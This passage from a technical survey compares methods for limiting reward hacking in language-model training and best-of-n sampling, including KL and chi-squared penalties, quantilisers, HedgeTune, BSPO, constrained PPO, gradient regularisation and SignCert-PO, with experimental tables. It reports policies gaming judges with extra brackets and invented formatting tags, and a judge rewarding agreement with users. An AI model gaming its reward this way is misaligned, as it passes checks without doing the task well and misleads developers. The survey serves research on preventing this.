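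The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy and pessimism did not. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because its β was the best of those tried, while best-of-n always used all 8,192 draws. A smaller n would have avoided some of the hacking.

They attribute the modest gains to the answers all being either right or wrong, the case where theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whether every step of a proof is correct, but they did not test this. The more reliable benefit was stability. With β fixed, accuracy hardly ever fell as the number of draws increased, so a developer could use the whole computing budget without first finding the n at which hacking begins.

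### Counting wins instead of reward

These results measure average true reward. Best-of-n looks better when judged by win rate, the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL. This makes sense because both best-of-n and the win rate depend only on how responses rank, not on the distances between their scores. But the result doesn't rule out hacking, because a response that beats another under the proxy can still be worse under the true reward.

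The choice of measure also affects when hacking becomes visible. If we judge the three-response example by true reward and count ties as half a win, the best of 30 wins 90% of comparisons with the reference policy and the best of 100 still wins 86%. The average true reward falls below the reference policy's at n = 164, but the win rate stays above 50% until about n = 640, because a hack counts as one loss however harmful it is. The win rate may be more sensible for a chatbot whose worst answers are only unhelpful, but it understates the harm from the rare disasters that a quantiliser's cap is meant to limit.

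### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and picks response i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its reward. At λ = 0, all n responses are equally likely to be picked, so the method is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the KL-optimal policy with β = 1/λ.

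The benefit of softening depends on whether the formula uses raw scores or ranks. In the three-response example with 1,000 draws, softening with raw scores gives a true reward of at most about 0.11, because the hack still scores far higher than the other responses. Softening with ranks gives a true reward of about 0.93 at λ = 100, compared with −2.79 for ordinary best-of-n with the same number of draws.

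Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, randomises the number of draws instead. It takes a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, draws that many responses and returns the best. If k + 1 is the number of draws, the returned response has rank u with density (k + 1)uᵏ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}\,(k+1)\,u^k=(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

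The exponential factor makes this very similar to an exponential tilt of the ranks. Best-of-Poisson's KL exceeds the smallest possible for the same average rank by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore imitate KL-penalised training at many strengths without training a model for each. But because Best-of-Poisson closely imitates the KL-optimal policy, it is just as open to hacking. In the example, it peaks at 0.776, slightly below the peak for ordinary best-of-n.

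### Choosing the setting with HedgeTune

All these methods have a setting that can be too aggressive. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses it using a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates how the average true reward would change with the setting, and searches for the point where the change is zero. For best-of-n the condition is

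$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where r_true(u) is the average true reward of responses at rank u. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true reward have zero covariance among the responses the method returns. At that point, favouring higher-ranked responses any further would bring no more true reward.

The search is simple if there is only one such point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, but this is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.71 at n = 25, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. Best-of-n does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, as in the three-response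 example. Otherwise HedgeTune may settle on the wrong turning point. Even where the theorem holds, hacking need not happen, because the true reward may rise steadily.

In a first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy reward equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. When they reversed the top 5% in this way, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

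They also used the set-up of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. In runs where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero. Ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n also avoided the fall, so much of the benefit comes from tuning rather than from the softer choice.

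Tuning requires a measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that would be too expensive to run on every response. This is practical for common errors, but it misses any hack absent from the calibration set. If the calibration responses in the three-response example included no hack, the true reward would seem to keep rising with n, and HedgeTune would select the largest n available. A quantiliser with a fixed q keeps its cap without calibration data, but choosing a q that makes the cap low enough still requires an estimate of how much harm the reference policy does.

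## What happens when the devices are tested side by side?

Most experiments so far compare one new method with a KL penalty and perhaps one or two others. Three studies of language models run several methods against the same reward model. In each study the newly proposed method usually wins, but the ranking of the other methods changes from study to study. Some of the winners' lead comes from how long training ran and which penalty strengths the researchers tried.

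### Staying within the reward model's data

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but a reward model may also be accurate on responses that the reference policy is unlikely to produce. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the policy close to the data the reward model was trained on. Their reward model has a second output layer, trained to predict the next token of responses in the preference data. They treat a token as unsupported if this layer gives it a probability below 10⁻⁴.

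The method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the reward predictions of PPO's critic. After an unsupported token, the critic learns to predict −15, which is lower than any reward the response could receive, so training makes that token less likely. After a supported token, the critic learns its prediction as usual. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

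To check whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores, they collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with a response from the starting model. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of the pairs with only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% of the pairs with at least one unsupported token.

The test is a hard cut-off, so its threshold matters. Suppose each answer in the three-response example is a single token and the preference data come from the reference policy. The hack has a probability of 0.001, so a threshold of 10⁻⁴ allows it, and training with no other penalty ends with a policy that always hacks. A threshold of 0.01 excludes the hack and gives a true reward of 1. The test also applies to each token separately. A 100-token response passes the 10⁻⁴ threshold if every token has a probability of 0.001, even though the whole response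 has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Alpaca-7B, against reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They compared BSPO with PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO, and two ensembles of four reward models, one using the minimum score and the other a variance penalty. BSPO's gold score kept rising at all three reward model sizes and ended highest, while most of the other methods overoptimised. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at KL distances where policies trained with KL penalties of several strengths had already begun to get worse.

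A smaller test used reward models trained on an existing preference dataset instead of gold-model labels, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model:

| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test had no KL-penalised run. For the main experiment, the paper lists the settings for BSPO and the reward models but doesn't report how the other methods were tuned, so the baselines might have performed better with better tuning. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked about equally well for BSPO, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed its improvement.

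### Constrained PPO

Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, stops pushing the proxy reward up once it reaches a target. As Dai and colleagues describe their version, the developer first trains without a KL penalty and notes the proxy reward at which the gold score peaks. After several such runs, the lowest of these values becomes the target θ. A new run then looks for the policy closest to the reference that reaches the target:

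$$\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\theta.$$

Each update gives weight μ to the proxy reward and 1 − μ to staying close to the reference policy. The algorithm raises μ when the proxy reward is below the target and lowers μ when it is above the target. A negative μ pushes the proxy reward back down.

The exact solution to this problem is again the exponential tilt, with β set so that the average reward equals θ. Constrained PPO is therefore a KL penalty that adjusts β automatically, and at the exact optimum it can do no better than a well-chosen fixed β. In the three-response example, the best θ is 0.154, which gives the same policy as β = 3.2, with a true reward of 0.108.

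Real training does not always find that policy, and you cannot tell from the proxy reward alone whether it has. A policy that gives the hack 3.1% of the time and otherwise the ordinary answer also has a proxy reward of 0.154, but its true reward is −0.154. Dai and colleagues saw something similar in their runs, where the proxy reward stayed near the target while the gold score kept changing and response length varied unpredictably. However, Dai and colleagues changed how μ is limited and applied the method to one learned reward model, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues had combined several rule-based rewards, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

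### Reference resets and flat optima

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory they should add little, since k stages at strength β have the same optimum as one stage at β/k, as in the earlier five-stage example. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps to one with β = 0.06 and no resets, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

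The researchers attribute this to how training approaches each optimum. Within a stage, the proxy reward soon stops rising, but the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) keeps shrinking. Meanwhile, the policy settles where small changes to its parameters matter less, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses. The next stage then starts from a region where the scores are more reliable.

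They argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors. Almost identical responses should have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy rewards suggests a mistake. If a fraction P of the policy's response pairs have true rewards within 1 point of each other but proxy rewards more than 3 points apart, the paper's inequality implies that the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is at least 0.098P above the lowest possible.

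Gradient regularisation favours flat regions directly, by adding a penalty on the size of the gradient. If L is the training loss, the algorithm computes the gradient g, moves the parameters temporarily by εg, computes a second gradient g′ there, and updates with

$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The correction is large when the gradient changes a lot over a small distance. This method needs no reference policy.

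The argument linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward. Neither assumption fits text very well, since changing one digit can make a correct proof wrong. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, for example if it overrates all long answers. The researchers warn that gradient regularisation could make hacking worse in that case.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models in three settings. For RLHF, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference data and judged the results, and each run stopped early according to its win rate in training. For school mathematics (GSM8K), the reward came either from a rule-based checker or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives win rates against reference answers for RLHF and accuracies for mathematics:

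| Training | RLHF, 0.5B | RLHF, 1.5B | RLHF, 3B | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – | – | – |
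| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Reward hacking was clearest in the runs scored by a judge. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented most of that damage. But with the rule-based checker, which gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and 3 for formatting, the KL penalty lowered accuracy. Gradient regularisation produced slightly worse formatting but more correct answers than training without a penalty.

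The researchers repeated the whole RLHF pipeline with three seeds at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale. Gradient regularisation won 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% of comparisons, resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and the fixed KL penalty won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Resets came first only on the third seed, which had the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularisation led by about 2 percentage points on average, far less than the variation between seeds.

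The RLHF tuning did not favour gradient regularisation. For the two smaller models, the researchers tried three strengths for it and five for the KL penalty. On mathematics they tuned neither strength, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, which they did not do for the KL penalty. The KL penalty's mathematics results may therefore be further from its best.

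### Rewards that change sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the widest set of methods among these studies. Its own method, SignCert-PO, is based on how GRPO-type algorithms learn. These algorithms calculate each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for its group. They make a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that changes the sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

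SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could change. Like AdvPO, it uses the numbers in the reward model's last layer, here written h, and considers errors in their weights. If h̄ is the group's average, the smallest change in the weights that flips the sign of an advantage A has size

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which reduces its size by ε times the distance between h and h̄. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 2, an advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.3, while one of 0.1 becomes −0.1. The developer chooses the fraction q of responses whose advantages should change sign, and the algorithm sets ε for each batch to match.

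The researchers compared SignCert-PO with a KL penalty, BSPO, AdvPO and an ensemble of three smaller reward models, which used the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies on two tasks, and measured how often the gold model preferred the result to a reference answer:

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
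|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| KL penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

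SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. With Pythia 1B, it finished 39 points ahead of the KL penalty, but that lead depends mostly on when training stopped. The KL-penalised policy peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain about 6 points from switching. But recognising the peak requires a measure of true quality, so a method that stays near its peak is still useful.

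The KL penalty may also have been poorly tuned for Pythia 1B. The researchers tried strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, but none between 0.01 and 0.1. The gradient regularisation study, which had the same task, policy and gold model, used strengths from 0.03 to 0.08, and its KL-penalised policy won 62.2% of comparisons. But that study also had more than twice as many preference pairs, so the penalty strength may explain only part of the difference.

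SignCert-PO still needs a sufficient KL penalty. When the penalty was only 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Its advantage also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. With 116,000 preference pairs it won easily, and with ten times as many its win rate was still higher, at 78% to 55%. With 2.3 million pairs, the reward model had begun to overfit, and the KL penalty alone won 64% of comparisons while SignCert-PO won at most 56%. The reward model was still more accurate under SignCert-PO, so more accurate scores do not always lead to better responses.

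The method probably misses some hacks that score far above the rest of their group, because a response with a large advantage keeps most of its weight unless its features are very unusual. Most of the reduction falls on responses whose rewards are close to the group average, and a version that used only the size of the advantage still achieved 54.3% with Pythia 1B.

### Weights, selection and prompts

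Wahi compares three places where optimisation can happen: training the model's weights, choosing among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Rewriting the prompt can exploit a judge without any training. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge favoured, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Limiting the number of prompt edits is a weaker safeguard than a KL penalty, because one added sentence can change behaviour completely.

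The numerical comparison uses five outputs and two proxies. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that the starting distribution gives 4% of the time. The second gives its highest score to a worthless output that appears half the time. Wahi calculated the results for a KL penalty, best-of-n and a simplified model of prompting. The formulas for the chi-squared penalty, the quantiliser and the reward ceiling make it possible to add those three. The table gives the best true reward that each can reach:

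| Method | Rare outputs overrated | Common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| KL penalty | 0.666 | 0.309 |
| Best-of-n | 0.680 | 0.309 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.761 | 0.309 |
| Quantiliser or reward ceiling | 0.793 | 0.310 |

In the first column, as in the three-response example, the KL penalty does worst and the quantiliser and reward ceiling do best. The chi-squared penalty beats best-of-n here, whereas it lost in that example. The gaps are much smaller because the errors are smaller and the hacks are less rare. In the second column, every method does best when it changes almost nothing. Simplified prompting ended at 0.603 with the first proxy and 0.042 with the second, so its limited flexibility did not protect against an error that was already common.

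### What each method costs

The methods differ more in what a developer has to know than in how much computing time they need. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO and the KL penalty both took about 7.5 seconds per training step, while BSPO took 9.9 and AdvPO 10.9. In one mathematics experiment, gradient regularisation raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

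| Method | Extra models or work in training | Responses sampled per answer in use | Settings | Information needed to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Frozen reference model | 1 | β | True-quality scores for several runs |
| Chi-squared penalty | Frozen reference model | 1 | β | True-quality scores, or the reward model's typical error and the coverage of a good policy |
| Occupancy penalty | Discriminator and fresh runs of the reference policy | 1 | λ | Correlation between proxy and true reward |
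| Constrained PPO | Frozen reference model and trial runs | 1 | Target reward | True-quality scores throughout the trial runs |
| Ensemble | Usually three to five reward models | 1 | λ, or none for the minimum | True-quality scores to set λ |
| AdvPO | Matrix of embeddings and a set of reference responses | 1 | Size of the uncertainty | Preference data and true-quality scores |
| BSPO | Second output layer on the reward model | 1 | Probability threshold and minimum value | Preference data and the lowest possible reward |
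| Reward ceiling | None beyond the KL penalty | 1 | Ceiling and β | Scores of good, honest answers |
| Reference resets | Frozen reference model and many more steps | 1 | β and reset interval | True-quality scores for several runs |
| Gradient regularisation | Second gradient for every update | 1 | γ and ε | True-quality scores for several runs |
| SignCert-PO | Almost none beyond the KL penalty | 1 | q and β | True-quality scores for several runs |
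| Best-of-n or quantiliser | None, but the reward model stays in use | n | n or q | True-quality scores, or the reference policy's average harm |

True-quality scores appear throughout the last column, but they help only if they cover the responses that optimisation will favour. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation, and the KL-optimal policy with the equivalent of β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time.

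Dandapanthula and colleagues then corrected the judge's scores wherever they had a true label. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error was still above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct and revealed nothing about the judge's bias. When they instead drew answers from a distribution based on the judge-optimised policy, with extra weight on its less likely answers, the same number of labels reduced the error to 2.1%. Ordinary responses pose the same problem for a developer who uses them to tune a penalty rather than to correct a judge.

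### How far to trust the rankings

When the reward comes from a learned model or a judge, some restraint usually works better than none, as Laidlaw and colleagues also found. The KL penalty is rarely the best method, but it often works well alongside others. Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty with their ensembles, and SignCert-PO also needs one. With a rule-based reward, training with a KL penalty was no better than training without one, and sometimes clearly worse.

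Most other rankings reverse somewhere:

- **Ensembles:** They improved on single reward models for Coste and colleagues and for Eisenstein and colleagues. In the SignCert-PO comparison, the ensemble did worse than the starting model with Pythia 1B, and larger members did not help.
- **BSPO:** It beat every other method in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. In the later comparison it came first with Qwen 1.5B on summaries, but fell 27 points behind the KL penalty with Qwen 3B.
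- **Reference resets:** On summaries, they raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% with Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% with Qwen 0.5B, but did nothing for Qwen 1.5B. On instructions, they did worse than a fixed reference at 3 billion parameters.

Some reversals may come from the way researchers treat competing methods. The SignCert-PO researchers found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO, so they wrote their own versions. They ran several of the larger baselines only once. For the larger policies, they fixed the KL strength in advance but tried six values of q for their own method. They also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

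The judges are another weak point, because in most of these experiments the same model labels the preference data and scores the final policy. In the SignCert-PO study, a second judge from a different model family ranked the methods in the same order with Pythia 1B, but SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60.0% to 43.7%. The order may therefore be more reliable than the size of the gains.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to larger models, since no policy in the three studies exceeds 7 billion parameters. SignCert-PO's lead over the KL penalty on summaries shrank from 39 points with Pythia 1B to 8 with Pythia 2.8B and under 2 with Pythia 6.9B, although the reward models and judges also changed. Gradient regularisation's lead in RLHF grew from about 2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 6 at 3 billion.

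None of the three studies includes a chi-squared penalty, a reward ceiling or a quantiliser. They also leave out some of each other's best methods. Three researchers worked on both the gradient regularisation and SignCert-PO papers, yet neither paper tests the other's method. On summaries with Pythia 1B, reference resets won 78.1% of comparisons with about 280,000 preference pairs, while SignCert-PO won at most 68.0% with about 580,000. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the SignCert-PO paper left out the method's strongest competitor on that task.
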